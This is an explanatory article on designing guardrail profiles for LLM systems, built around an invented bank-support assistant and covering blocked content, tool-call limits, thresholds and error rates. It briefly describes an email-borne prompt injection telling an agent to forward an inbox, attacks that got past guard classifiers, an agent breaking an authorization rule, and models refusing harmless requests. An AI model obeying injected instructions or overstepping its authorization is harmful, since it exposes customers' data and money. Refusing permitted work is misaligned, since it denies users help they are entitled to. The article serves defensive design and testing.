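# Guardrail profiles for LLM systems: blocked content and actions, citation requirements, redaction and fail-closed behaviour

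## What is a guardrail profile, and what does it contain?

A guardrail profile is a named, versioned set of rules that a guardrail enforces around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots. The guardrail is software that runs outside the model, inspects its inputs, outputs or attempted actions, and can intervene. The profile specifies which content and actions to block, which statements need a citation, which details to remove, and what to do when a check cannot run.

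A hypothetical bank has a support assistant that answers customers' questions from the bank's published terms, looks up accounts and refunds fees. Most of the assistant's possible errors are fairly mundane, such as misstating a fee, recommending a fund, printing a full account number, or refunding the same customer six times in an afternoon. These errors arise at different places in the system, so this section first traces a single request through it.

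### The path of a request

A bank customer types, "Why did I pay a $10 monthly fee, and can I have it back?" The bank's application receives the message before the model does. The application adds instructions that the bank's developers wrote (the system prompt) and the earlier turns of the conversation. It also searches the bank's published terms and adds the passages that look relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

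The model takes in the whole bundle as one long text and produces more text. Part of that text can be a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as an account lookup. The model has no direct connection to the bank's systems, so the application runs the function and feeds the result back as text. The model may then request another tool, here a refund, and the loop repeats until it answers the customer.

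```
customer --(1)--> application --> model --(5)--> customer
                      ^           |   ^
                     (2)         (3) (4)
                      |           v   |
               published terms  bank's systems

(1) user input   (2) retrieved text   (3) tool call
(4) tool result  (5) final output
```

The five numbered places are the interception points, where a check can run. Vendors use different names for roughly the same points. NVIDIA calls them "rails" in *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library. Microsoft lists four "intervention points" for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), an open format for writing guardrail rules, has eight.

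| Interception point | NeMo Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry | ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | input rail | user input | input |
| Retrieved text | retrieval rail | no separate point; developers tag documents inside the prompt | pre_model_call, which covers everything sent to the model |
| Tool call | execution rail | tool call (preview) | pre_tool_call |
| Tool result | execution rail | tool response (preview) | post_tool_call |
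| Final output | output rail | output | output |

NeMo also has dialog rails, which steer a conversation over several turns. The remaining ACS points fall at the start and end of a session and directly after the model's response.

Where a check runs limits what it can stop. A check on the final output can stop a wrong statement about a refund but not the refund itself, because the money has already moved. A check on the customer's message runs before the model has produced anything, so it cannot catch an invented fee. Each check also adds delay. Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds per intervention point in Foundry, or 200 to 400 milliseconds for a reply that involves one tool call and passes through all four points.

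An action that takes another route is never checked. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent (an LLM system that acts through tools) can turn a decision into an effect. A gateway is a checkpoint between the application and its tool servers, and the simplest one the paper analyses is guaranteed to check only one of these routes. If the bank's refund function runs inside the application instead of on a separate tool server, its calls don't pass through such a gateway.

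### Guardrails, training and instructions

Developers can influence what an LLM produces through training as well as guardrails. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces some of that feedback with critique against written principles. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) credits these methods with substantial gains but lists refusal of harmless requests as a persistent failure. A more basic problem for the bank is that training changes how likely the model is to produce a given reply but does not keep a running total of each customer's refunds.

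Sources use the word "guardrail" differently. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) applies it both to intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, and to external ones, which limit what an agent can do. It counts training as intrinsic, along with trained classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, although such classifiers often run as separate software and are guardrails in the sense above. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts alignment training with guardrails as external constraints, but also lists adversarial training as a layer of guardrails.

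Hyland-Wood and colleagues warn against trusting intrinsic guardrails, citing a study in which attacks got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Their intrinsic group includes classifiers, so the warning also applies to many of the checks in a typical profile.

Instructions in the system prompt are the easiest control to add, and most applications have them. Microsoft calls them useful but not enforceable, because the model receives them in the same stream as the customer's message, the retrieved documents and possibly an attacker's text. All of this text can affect the model's output, and nothing outside the model enforces the instructions.

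Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reports a small test of this on a demonstration bank-support agent. The agent had to verify authorization before it read or changed the records of customers in a sensitive risk tier. On 72 synthetic prompts, the original agent broke the rule in 8% of cases. A defensive prompt reduced that to 6%, and a coded rule outside the model reduced it to 0%. None of the three versions obstructed permitted requests. The gap between 8% and 6% is only one or two cases, so the test can hardly show whether the defensive prompt helped. The original agent failed because only its deposit-account service called the authorization gate, which itself worked. Loans, brokerage and client records had shipped later without it.

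### The bank's profile

A profile for the bank's assistant could look like this.

```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: no real bank, and no vendor's actual format
profile: bank-support
version: 12
scope: retail customers, web and app chat
mode: enforce                   # the alternative is record_only
if_a_check_cannot_run: block    # fail closed
message: "I can't do that here. Our staff can help you by phone."
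rules:
  investment_advice:
    check: final_output, judge model, "Does this recommend an investment to this customer?"
    if_yes: block
  account_closure:
    check: tool_call, code, tool == close_account
    if_yes: block
  refund_cap:
    check: tool_call, code, tool == refund_fee and refunded_today + amount > 100 USD
    if_yes: block
  fee_citation:
    check: final_output, code and classifier, fee statement has no citation or grounding < 0.7
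    if_yes: block
  account_numbers:
    check: final_output, code, text matches the account-number pattern
    if_yes: redact
```

The scope defines which traffic the rules apply to. An assistant for the bank's staff would need a different profile, since staff may have reason to see full account numbers. Each rule has an interception point, a check and a verdict. The five possible verdicts are allow, block, redact, ask a person, and only record. ACS has the same five under the names allow, deny, transform, escalate and warn. "Allow" has no line in the bank's file because it applies whenever no rule fires.

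The refund rule depends on the customer's total for the day, which the tool call does not contain. In ACS, the guardrail keeps no memory between checks, so the application must supply everything relevant each time. The bank's application would have to fetch the total from its own ledger, because a total that came from the model would defeat the rule.

A threshold converts a score into a decision. For example, Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running models, can score an answer's grounding, which is the degree to which a source text supports it. With the threshold at 0.7, Bedrock blocks any answer that scores lower. The threshold can range from 0 to 0.99; AWS rejects 1 because it would block everything. *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives a banking example in which the source text lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit-card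 payments. An answer that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge counts as ungrounded, even though the figure appears in the source.

A threshold means little unless the reader knows whether the guardrail blocks scores above or below it. Raising a grounding threshold blocks more content, whereas raising a hateful-language threshold blocks less.

The version number lets the bank say which rules were in force on a given day. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock keeps an editable working draft, from which the customer creates numbered versions. However, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, and customers receive the updates automatically. A version number therefore fixes the bank's settings but not necessarily the filters' verdicts, so the bank would have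 to repeat its tests even if it had not changed the file.

In record-only mode, the guardrail runs every check and logs the result but blocks nothing. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends this "detect mode" for finding wrong verdicts before they affect customers. The risk is that someone leaves the guardrail in this mode. DefenseClaw, a guardrail tool from Cisco, defaults to "observe" mode, which records would-be blocks as alerts, and an operator has to switch it to "action" mode to enforce them.

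The line about checks that cannot run covers cases such as a judge model timing out. The bank fails closed, meaning that it blocks in these cases. Products differ in how they handle such failures, and some let the customer choose.

### Three kinds of check

The bank's file uses fixed code, a trained classifier and a judge model. Kore.ai, which sells a platform for building AI agents, sorts checks into the same three tiers on its documentation page *Guardrails*.

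Fixed code compares values, counts, or searches for a pattern. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same input, so it is the natural choice for the refund cap and the ban on closing accounts. But that result can still be wrong. In Kore.ai's pattern matcher, for example, a pattern longer than 500 characters never matches anything, so a rule that passes a text when the pattern is absent would pass every text. Kore.ai's validation step gives a warning, but it only helps if someone reads it.

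A classifier is a model trained to make one narrow judgement, such as whether a text is hateful or whether a source supports an answer. It returns a label or a score and handles wordings that no pattern covers. It also makes errors that are hard to predict from the written rule.

A judge model is a language model that answers a question about a text, in the bank's case whether an answer recommends an investment. The question is easy to write, but one line probably isn't detailed enough. Cisco uses nearly the same case to introduce Policy Studio, a tool for writing such rules. A retail bank's assistant should explain how a 401(k), an American retirement savings account, works, but under US financial rules it may not be able to tell a customer whether to move savings into index funds. Many answers fall between the two. In Cisco's example, a draft policy misses hypothetical phrasings and allows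 replies that only compare past returns but still steer the customer towards one investment.

Cisco's remedy is a much longer document that defines the conduct, distinguishes it from similar conduct and works through borderline cases. A language model reads the document at run time to decide each case. Cisco's own documents for common risks run past 300 lines per technique. The company reports that several leading models using these documents reach the same decision on the same input, but its announcement gives no figures.

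Microsoft sensibly advises using a coded rule when a structured field is enough to decide the matter, and a model only when no field is. For example, a rule can identify account closure from the tool's name, but investment advice needs a model because no field identifies it.

### How products arrange the same parts

| Product | The whole set of rules | One rule | Where checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
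| Amazon Bedrock | guardrail | filter, or policy | prompt and response |
| Microsoft Foundry | guardrail | control | user input, tool call, tool response, output |
| Cisco Multicloud Defense | AI Guardrails Profile | guardrail | prompt only, as of July 2025 |
| ACS | manifest | policy | eight points |
| Kore.ai | GUARDRAILS block | guardrail | input, output, tool input, tool output, handoff to another agent |

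Bedrock organises a guardrail by type of filter. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists filters for harmful content, prompt attacks, denied topics, specific words and sensitive information, plus grounding checks and "automated reasoning" checks, which test an answer against logical rules. A guardrail needs at least one filter and a message for blocked text. Bedrock runs the configured filters on the input in parallel. If one blocks the input, Bedrock sends the customer the message and discards the model's output. Otherwise, Bedrock checks the response, then returns it unchanged, masks the sensitive parts or replaces it with the message.

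Foundry's unit is the control, which combines a risk, one or more intervention points and an action. The action is either "annotate" or "annotate and block", but only "annotate and block" is available for agents.

Cisco's *AI Guardrails Profile* comes closest to the term "guardrail profile". It groups its checks into security, privacy and safety. According to *Create an AI Guardrails Profile*, an administrator sets a name, a direction and a fallback action for a lost connection, and switches detection on or off for each item. The administrator then attaches the profile to a set of network policy rules. In the July 2025 documentation, "Prompt" is the only supported direction, so the profile could not include the bank's rules on citations and account numbers, which apply to the output.

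The bank's five rules do not fit neatly into Bedrock or Foundry either. In Bedrock, investment advice would be a denied topic (AWS's own example is a banking assistant), the sensitive-information filter would handle account numbers, and the grounding check would cover part of the citation rule. But AWS describes these filters as working on prompts and responses, and none of them sets a daily limit on refunds. Foundry can intercept a tool call, but its list of risks, which includes hate, violence, personal data and "task adherence", does not include amounts of money. The refund cap fits ACS much better because an ACS rule can read a tool's name and arguments.

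Many vendors and researchers reserve the word "guardrail" for content. Kore.ai lists business rules separately, as "constraints", and *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) treats content guardrails and action controls as complementary layers. A bank that buys a product with "guardrails" in its name may therefore still need a second component to control refunds.

AWS also uses the exact phrase "guardrail profile" for a routing setting. In *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference*, it means a list of the server regions where AWS may run guardrail checks, with identifiers such as `us.guardrail.v1:0`. This setting is easy to confuse with the guardrail's rules because it is in the same configuration request as the thresholds and messages. It contains no rules about content, but it affects privacy. AWS notes that when this routing is on, prompts and outputs may leave the customer's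 primary region, though they stay within the same geography.

### Misses and false blocks

A check can be wrong in two ways.

| | The guardrail lets it through | The guardrail stops it |
|---|---|---|
| **The profile forbids it** | Miss: the assistant recommends a fund to a customer | Correct block |
| **The profile permits it** | Correct pass | False block: the customer asks how a 401(k) works and gets the refusal message |

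The miss rate is the share of forbidden texts and actions that a check misses, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted ones that it blocks. If the check uses a score, moving the threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other. For example, AWS's older grounding check lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so a polite and accurate answer about fees can score below 0.7 and be blocked.

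A guardrail can't be judged by its miss rate alone, because one that blocks everything has no misses. Microsoft's bank-support demonstration included a second test, on customers who pressured the agent by claiming authority they had not proved. No structured field separated these requests from honest ones. On 120 new synthetic cases, a hardened prompt and a classifier each reduced the misses to zero, but the hardened prompt mishandled 47% of the legitimate requests, for instance by refusing them, while the classifier mishandled 27%. The classifier is clearly the better control here, but few banks could accept a 27% rate, which was also the rate before either fix.

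When violations are rare, even a low false-block rate can mean that most blocked answers were acceptable. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 50 contain personal investment advice, and the check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 2%. It stops 45 of the 50, but also 199 of the other 9,950. About four in five of the customers who see the refusal message had asked for nothing improper.

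These calculations assume someone has already decided which answers count as advice. According to Cisco's announcement, the owner of a policy often works out the boundary while labelling examples, so early and late labels follow different standards. If the bank decides in March that comparing past returns is advice, some of the correct passes it counted in February become misses, although the guardrail has not changed.

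## How does a profile specify blocked content?

To block investment advice, the bank needs a definition of it that software can check. The crudest form is a list of words. Short topic descriptions, written policies and classifiers with fixed harm categories capture more of a text's meaning.

Suppose the assistant has drafted these answers to three customers who asked about retirement savings.

- Explanation: "A 401(k) is a retirement account that comes with your job. Part of your pay goes into investments such as an index fund."
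- Recommendation: "You'd do better moving your savings into our index fund."
- Comparison: "Our savings account paid 2% last year and our equity fund returned 11%. Most customers your age have switched."

The bank permits the explanation and forbids the other two. The comparison never recommends anything outright, but it clearly steers the customer towards the fund.

| Form of the rule | Explanation (permitted) | Recommendation (forbidden) | Comparison (forbidden) |
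|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | false block | block | miss |
| Pattern | pass | block | miss |
| Harm classifier | pass | miss | miss |
| Denied topic, broadly defined | probably a false block | block | probably a block |
| Judge model with a written policy | pass | block | block |

The first two rows follow mechanically from the rules below. The other rows show the likely result based on each rule's wording, but a model makes those decisions and can get them wrong.

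### Word lists and patterns

For a word list, the author writes the forbidden words and the code looks for exact matches.

```yaml
words: ["index fund", "should invest", "buy shares"]
if_found: block
```

This list blocks the explanation because it mentions an index fund, and passes the comparison because "equity fund" is not on the list. Adding "equity fund" would catch the comparison but also every harmless sentence about equity funds, so a longer list doesn't solve the problem. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* gives a limit of 10,000 entries of at most three words each, so the phrase "moving your savings into" would be too long to add.

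A pattern (a regular expression) can require words to occur together:

```
\b(should|better|recommend)\b.*\bfund\b
```

It passes the explanation and blocks the recommendation. It still misses the comparison, and it would block "You should read the fund's terms first."

Word lists work best where the word itself is the problem. AWS suggests them for profanity and for the names of competitors or products.

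### Classifiers for fixed harms

With a harm classifier, the author chooses categories and sets a threshold for each, without writing a definition. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. AWS has hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct, plus prompt attacks. Neither list has a category for financial advice, so the bank's three answers should pass at any setting. The bank would still want this filter for abusive answers and customers' messages about self-harm, but the filter can't enforce the investment rule.

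The classifier assigns each text a level in every category, and Microsoft's levels measure severity. For violence, a mild scene in fiction is low, a graphic depiction of death is medium and terrorist propaganda is high. The default threshold, medium, blocks content rated medium or high in both prompts and answers. Microsoft trained and tested these text classifiers in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others, so a bank with Polish-speaking customers would need to test them in Polish.

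AWS's levels instead measure the classifier's confidence. In *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a "high" rating for hate means the classifier considers the text very likely to be hateful, however mild or severe it is. AWS's weakest filter could therefore block a mild but unmistakable insult that passes Microsoft's default filter.

| Threshold | AWS blocks | Microsoft flags, by its own description |
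|---|---|---|
| Low | high confidence only | low severity and above |
| Medium | medium and high confidence | medium severity and above |
| High | low, medium and high confidence | high severity only |

"High" is thus AWS's strictest setting and, on this description, Microsoft's most lenient. But Microsoft contradicted this description in June 2026, when its guardrail overview and its page about severity levels both labelled "Low" as "least restrictive" and "High" as "most restrictive".

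The labels may come from an older settings screen. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, describes how a customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud service spent four hours with support staff in September 2025 over wrongly blocked content. Support recommended "high", which, according to the documentation, would let more severe content through. The filter then blocked more, so "high" on that screen evidently meant strong blocking.

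Microsoft's configuration guide contains the same mix-up. Microsoft tells customers there to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, but on a severity scale, higher thresholds flag less content. On a page about a language model for Windows, Microsoft correctly describes "low" as the stricter choice. Rather than rely on the names, a bank can send a few texts of known severity through each setting and see which ones the filter blocks.

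Classifiers typically err by reacting to a text's subject instead of what the text says about it. In May 2026, a developer reported a likely case involving an assistant that answered vaccination questions from public-health sources (Rota, 2026, *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction*). Azure's filter reportedly accepted "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?" but rejected "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" and "So this vaccine doesn't cause autism?" The filter returned an error before the model produced anything, so the developer's instructions to stay factual had no effect.

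A Microsoft support moderator replied that the filter sometimes blocks safe input and suggested clearer wording. A volunteer moderator thought familiar misinformation phrases had triggered the filter. That is plausible, but Microsoft doesn't list medical misinformation as a category, and Rota posted only the error code, not the category that triggered the block. The filter blocked questions from people seeking the corrections that the service was meant to provide.

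### Denied topics

A denied topic covers a subject for which the vendor has no ready-made category. In AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the author supplies a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. A guardrail can hold 30 topics. The bank's topic, modelled on AWS's own example, might read:

```yaml
topic: Investment advice
definition: Questions, guidance or recommendations about where to put money to earn a return.
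samples: ["Should I invest in gold?", "Are shares safer than bonds?"]
if_detected: block
```

Bedrock checks the text against each topic and blocks it if it detects a match. A topic has no strength setting, so the bank can only adjust its wording.

Definitions this short tend to cover too much or too little. The 401(k) explanation is arguably guidance about where to put money, so this topic would probably block it. AWS tells authors not to write exceptions into a definition, which rules out adding "except general explanations" under its guidance. The bank could instead narrow the topic to "telling a customer to buy, sell or switch to a particular investment". That would allow the explanation, but probably also the comparison, which doesn't tell the customer to do anything. A clause about steering customers with past returns might block the comparison, but wording for any other borderline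 cases would have to fit within the same 200 characters.

AWS also lets the author choose whether to check for the topic in customers' messages, the assistant's answers or both. If the bank checks messages, "Should I invest in gold?" triggers a refusal before the assistant can offer an appointment with a licensed adviser.

### Written policies and judge models

A judge model can work from a policy of any reasonable length, including exceptions:

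```
1. Block an answer that recommends that this customer buy, sell or
   move money into an investment.
2. Block an answer that steers the customer towards one product, for
   example by comparing past returns or citing other customers' choices.
3. Allow a general explanation of how a product works, even if it
   names a type of investment.
4. Rule 3 does not excuse an answer that also breaks rule 1 or 2.
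Reply with the numbers of the broken rules, or "none".
```

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes how GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about its website, uses a second LLM call to compare each answer with numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. The call returns "False | None" for an acceptable answer, or "True" followed by rule numbers, such as "3, 4". Ordinary code can parse this output, and developers can see which rules the answer triggered.

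The team chose a single call for all the rules over a separate call for each because it was faster and cheaper and had shown good accuracy in testing, according to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024). The team accepted that a long combined prompt would be less transparent and might fail because of its complexity. It also identified false blocks as a risk to monitor once the service went live.

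Later evidence suggests that the right choice depends on the judge. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with written policies and tested whether models could list every rule that each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest expressed everything in invented terminology. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest.

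These figures understate how well judges would do in the bank's profile. A typical conversation broke five to seven rules, and one wrong entry made the whole list wrong, whereas the bank mostly needs to know whether an answer broke any rule. The drop from 54.0% to 35.3% is more relevant because the bank's policy also contains an exception.

Zhang and colleagues then had some models judge one rule at a time, with the related exceptions already attached. On the policies with exceptions, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model for applying written policies, rose from 12.1% to 64.7% on a score that also credits near-matches. GPT-5.5 improved less, from 56.8% to 69.9%. A team with a strong judge can probably check all the rules in one call, but a team with a small guard model (a model specialised in safety checks) should consider a separate call for each rule.

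The judges often matched a keyword without checking who said it or whether the sentence negated it. At the bank, such a judge might block "We can't tell you to move your savings into an index fund." The judges also applied exceptions too readily, because a single phrase seemed to fit. Rule 4 in the bank's policy guards against an answer that explains index funds for two sentences and then recommends one.

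Models can also struggle to enforce a policy that forbids normally acceptable content, which matters for a ban on investment advice. In *SingGuard* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, was right in 38.0% of cases where the policy forbade normally acceptable content, against 94.4% where the policy allowed it. A guard model trained to follow changing policies reached 57.0% on the forbidden content. Small models evidently fall back on their trained idea of harm, so the bank should test its judge on polite, helpful-sounding investment advice as well as on obvious violations.

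### Defining what the assistant is for

The rules so far list what to forbid. A support assistant has a narrow job, so the bank could instead list what the assistant is for and block everything else. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Uber runs in production. Each agent has lists of permitted and forbidden intents, with separate lists for users' requests and the agent's responses.

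A language model drafts the permitted list from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The guardrail then runs in record-only mode on real traffic, which reveals legitimate requests the draft left out. Pal and colleagues considered four architectures for applying the lists, but published only qualitative ratings of them.

| Architecture | How it decides | Classification performance | Performance on other agents | Operational complexity |
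|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding retrieval | converts the text to a vector and finds the most similar stored examples | low | low | high |
| Fine-tuned classifier | uses a model trained on the agents' own examples | medium | medium | medium |
| Hybrid | uses retrieval for clear cases and an LLM for the rest | high | high | high |
| LLM classifier | gives a model the lists and asks for "allow" or "block" | high | high | low |

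They chose the LLM classifier with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests at a median delay of 95 milliseconds. However, it wrongly approved 15% of a set of adversarial requests, compared with 7% for a slower alternative.

Pal and colleagues tested how best to write the boundary between allowed and forbidden messages by giving the same model five different specifications. The test had 2,000 messages for workplace, Slack, banking and travel agents. About half were forbidden, including both attacks and harmless requests outside the agent's job.

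| What the model received | Miss rate | False-block rate | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Permitted list | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Permitted list, revised once | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Forbidden list | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Both lists | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

The forbidden list alone caught 87.2% of attacks but few out-of-scope requests, because nobody can list every topic outside a banking assistant's scope. The comparison favours the permitted list, since the test's labels come from that list. The revision also drew on errors in the test, but accuracy stayed at about 96% when Pal and colleagues repeated the exercise on held-back messages.

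Adding the forbidden list to the permitted one cut misses from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the forbidden list adds nothing useful, but a bank might accept this trade if one piece of unlawful advice does far more harm than one needless refusal. The trade would look worse on live traffic, where violations are much rarer than in the test.

Pal and colleagues report false-block rates below 1% and miss rates below 2% in production. The system checks requests and final responses but not the tool calls between them, which need their own rules. For the bank, a permitted list would stop both forbidden answers, but it would also stop the 401(k) explanation unless the list included general questions about retirement accounts.

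### Measured error rates

General-purpose guard models do worse than Uber's production figures. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured misses and false blocks for 18 of them on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on models' responses. PolyGuard-8B had the best balance on prompts, missing 9.58% and falsely blocking 9.11%. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance on final responses, missing 10.60% and falsely blocking 14.76%. Google's ShieldGemma models leaned heavily towards false blocks, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4 leaned towards misses. Many of the unsafe prompts used attack techniques, so they were harder to classify than a bank's ordinary traffic.

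The labels behind such figures are uncertain. For a comparison on public benchmarks, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) kept an item only if at least one judge agreed with its published label. This removed about 16% of both requests and responses, and most of the removed items were labelled harmful. Two of the compared models helped select the items, so some of the discarded labels may have been right. Still, with this much disagreement over labels, a one-point difference between two guard models is weak evidence that one is better.

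A benchmark's average can also hide which violations a guard catches. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) split harmful requests by whether the model behind the guard refused or answered them. On the HarmBench benchmark, Qwen3Guard caught 65% of the requests the model refused and 40% of those it answered. Llama Guard 3 caught 22% and 2%, respectively. A guard matters most when the model would have answered, so it can contribute much less than its overall catch rate implies.

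### When violations are rare

In the earlier example of 10,000 answers a day, one in 200 answers broke the rules, which is a fairly high share. Suppose instead that a guardrail checks 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are forbidden, and it catches 95% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
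| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are right, or 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of forbidden messages, c the share of them that the check catches and f the false-block rate, then

```
share of blocks that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)
```

When very few messages are forbidden (p is tiny), the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on the false-block rate, f, than on the fraction of forbidden messages caught, c. Catching every forbidden message would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.1%.

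A 1% false-block rate may be optimistic for a general-purpose guard. On real harmless traffic, the guard model versions in *PGuard* (2026) flagged between 3.69% and 5.05% of text queries on average. At a 4% rate, the example would have 39,960 false blocks, and about 2% of all blocks would be correct.

This is also why precision, the share of flagged items that are violations, does not carry over from a benchmark to live traffic. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports 96.25% precision for its larger model on a test set in which half the examples break the policy. If the same error rates held on live traffic where one message in 1,000 breaks the policy, precision would be about 2.5%.

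A second check on the flagged messages reduces false blocks. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent, it would confirm about 900 of the 950 correct blocks and only 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so 90% of the remaining blocks would be correct. However, two models with similar training tend to misclassify the same texts, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Responses milder than a refusal

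False positives do less harm if the guardrail responds with something milder than a refusal. Record-only mode leaves the handling of flagged text to the application. Uber's system lets an agent's owner answer or redirect harmless out-of-scope requests. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

This kind of routing suits harms that depend on a model's ability, such as help with hacking. It would do little for the bank, because a weaker model can recommend an index fund just as easily. A fixed reply with a link to book an adviser would suit the bank better, and would still be somewhat useful to a customer who only wanted to know how a 401(k) works.

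## How does a profile specify blocked actions?

The bank needed several rules and exceptions to forbid investment advice, but it can forbid account closure in one line, because the assistant closes an account by calling a function named `close_account`. A refund is a tool call too, and it reaches the bank's application in roughly this form:

```
tool: refund_fee
arguments:
  account: "A-2207"     # text
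  fee_id: "F-881"       # text
  amount: 60.00         # number, USD
```

A tool call can be checked before it runs, when no money has moved. The tool's name comes from a fixed set and each argument has a type, so code can compare the amount with 100 and get the same answer every time, with no score threshold to tune. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) check calls at this point in *Progent*, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, for this reason and because they assume that all of an agent's external effects pass through tool calls, though an application can break that assumption.

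An action needs its own check even when the text around it is correct. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the diagnoses and proposed actions of LLMs that advise industrial plant operators separately, because a model can identify a fault correctly and then recommend something that the plant's procedures forbid. The bank's assistant could likewise explain a fee correctly and refund it to the wrong account.

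Content classifiers are little help in blocking actions. The ones Microsoft runs on tool calls in Foundry would probably allow a request to refund $60,000, since it contains nothing hateful or violent.

### Permitted and forbidden tools

Version 12 of the bank's profile forbids one tool by name and allows the rest. If the developers add a `change_address` tool, the assistant can use it immediately because no rule covers it. If the profile listed permitted tools instead, the guardrail would block the new tool until someone added it to the list. Microsoft's bank-support demonstration had a similar gap, because the services that shipped later never called the authorization gate.

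A permitted list is easier to write for tools than for conversation, because the application already contains a complete list of its tools, while nobody can list every harmless question about a topic such as retirement accounts.

AWS sells tool rules separately from its content filters, in a product that AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. Authors can also write in ordinary English, which the product converts to Cedar. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the decision follows a fixed order:

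1. If any matching rule forbids the call, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any matching rule permits the call, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

The bank's tool rules could then be very short:

```
permit: search_terms, lookup_account, refund_fee
forbid: close_account
```

The second line currently has no effect because step 3 already denies account closure. It becomes useful if someone later writes a broad permit, such as one for every account tool. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an unconditional forbid rule that an operator can add in an emergency to stop every tool.

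A fixed list has to cover whatever any customer might need, so `refund_fee` is available even in a conversation about opening hours. Progent narrows the list to the current task. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the LLM proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an indirect prompt injection, an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the LLM might propose allowing that too.

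Progent passes each proposal to a solver, a program that checks logical formulas. The new policy takes effect immediately if it only removes permissions, but needs approval first if it adds any. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, 6% of updates needed approval, and the attacks' success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

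*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on error-prone handwritten policies, and that hostile text in a tool result could lead an update to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step addresses the second problem if the approver can tell a legitimate expansion from a hostile one. But Progent also has a setting that approves every expansion automatically, which removes this protection.

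### Limits on arguments

A permitted refund tool can still refund too much, so a rule can also limit the amount. An AWS example allows one user, John, to process refunds of "$500 or less", but the condition in the code is `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but the reverse, writing `amount <= 500` when the policy says "less than $500", would allow a refund that the policy forbids. A test with exactly $500 would catch either mistake.

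Cedar rules can also require an exact value, a value from a list, or the presence of an optional field, and Progent's rules can match text patterns. The bank should set a lower limit on refunds as well as an upper one, because a negative refund would reduce the customer's total for the day. Free-text arguments, such as a note on the account, need the same kinds of checks as an answer because they may recommend a fund or contain a card number.

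### The refund cap, step by step

Suppose a customer has paid three $60 fees and asks for all three back in one afternoon. The bank wants to refund at most $100 per customer per day.

| Request | Limit of $100 per call | Cap of $100 per customer and day |
|---|---|---|
| First $60 | allow; $60 refunded so far | 0 + 60 = 60, allow |
| Second $60 | allow; $120 refunded so far | 60 + 60 = 120, block |
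| Third $60 | allow; $180 refunded so far | 60 + 60 = 120, block |

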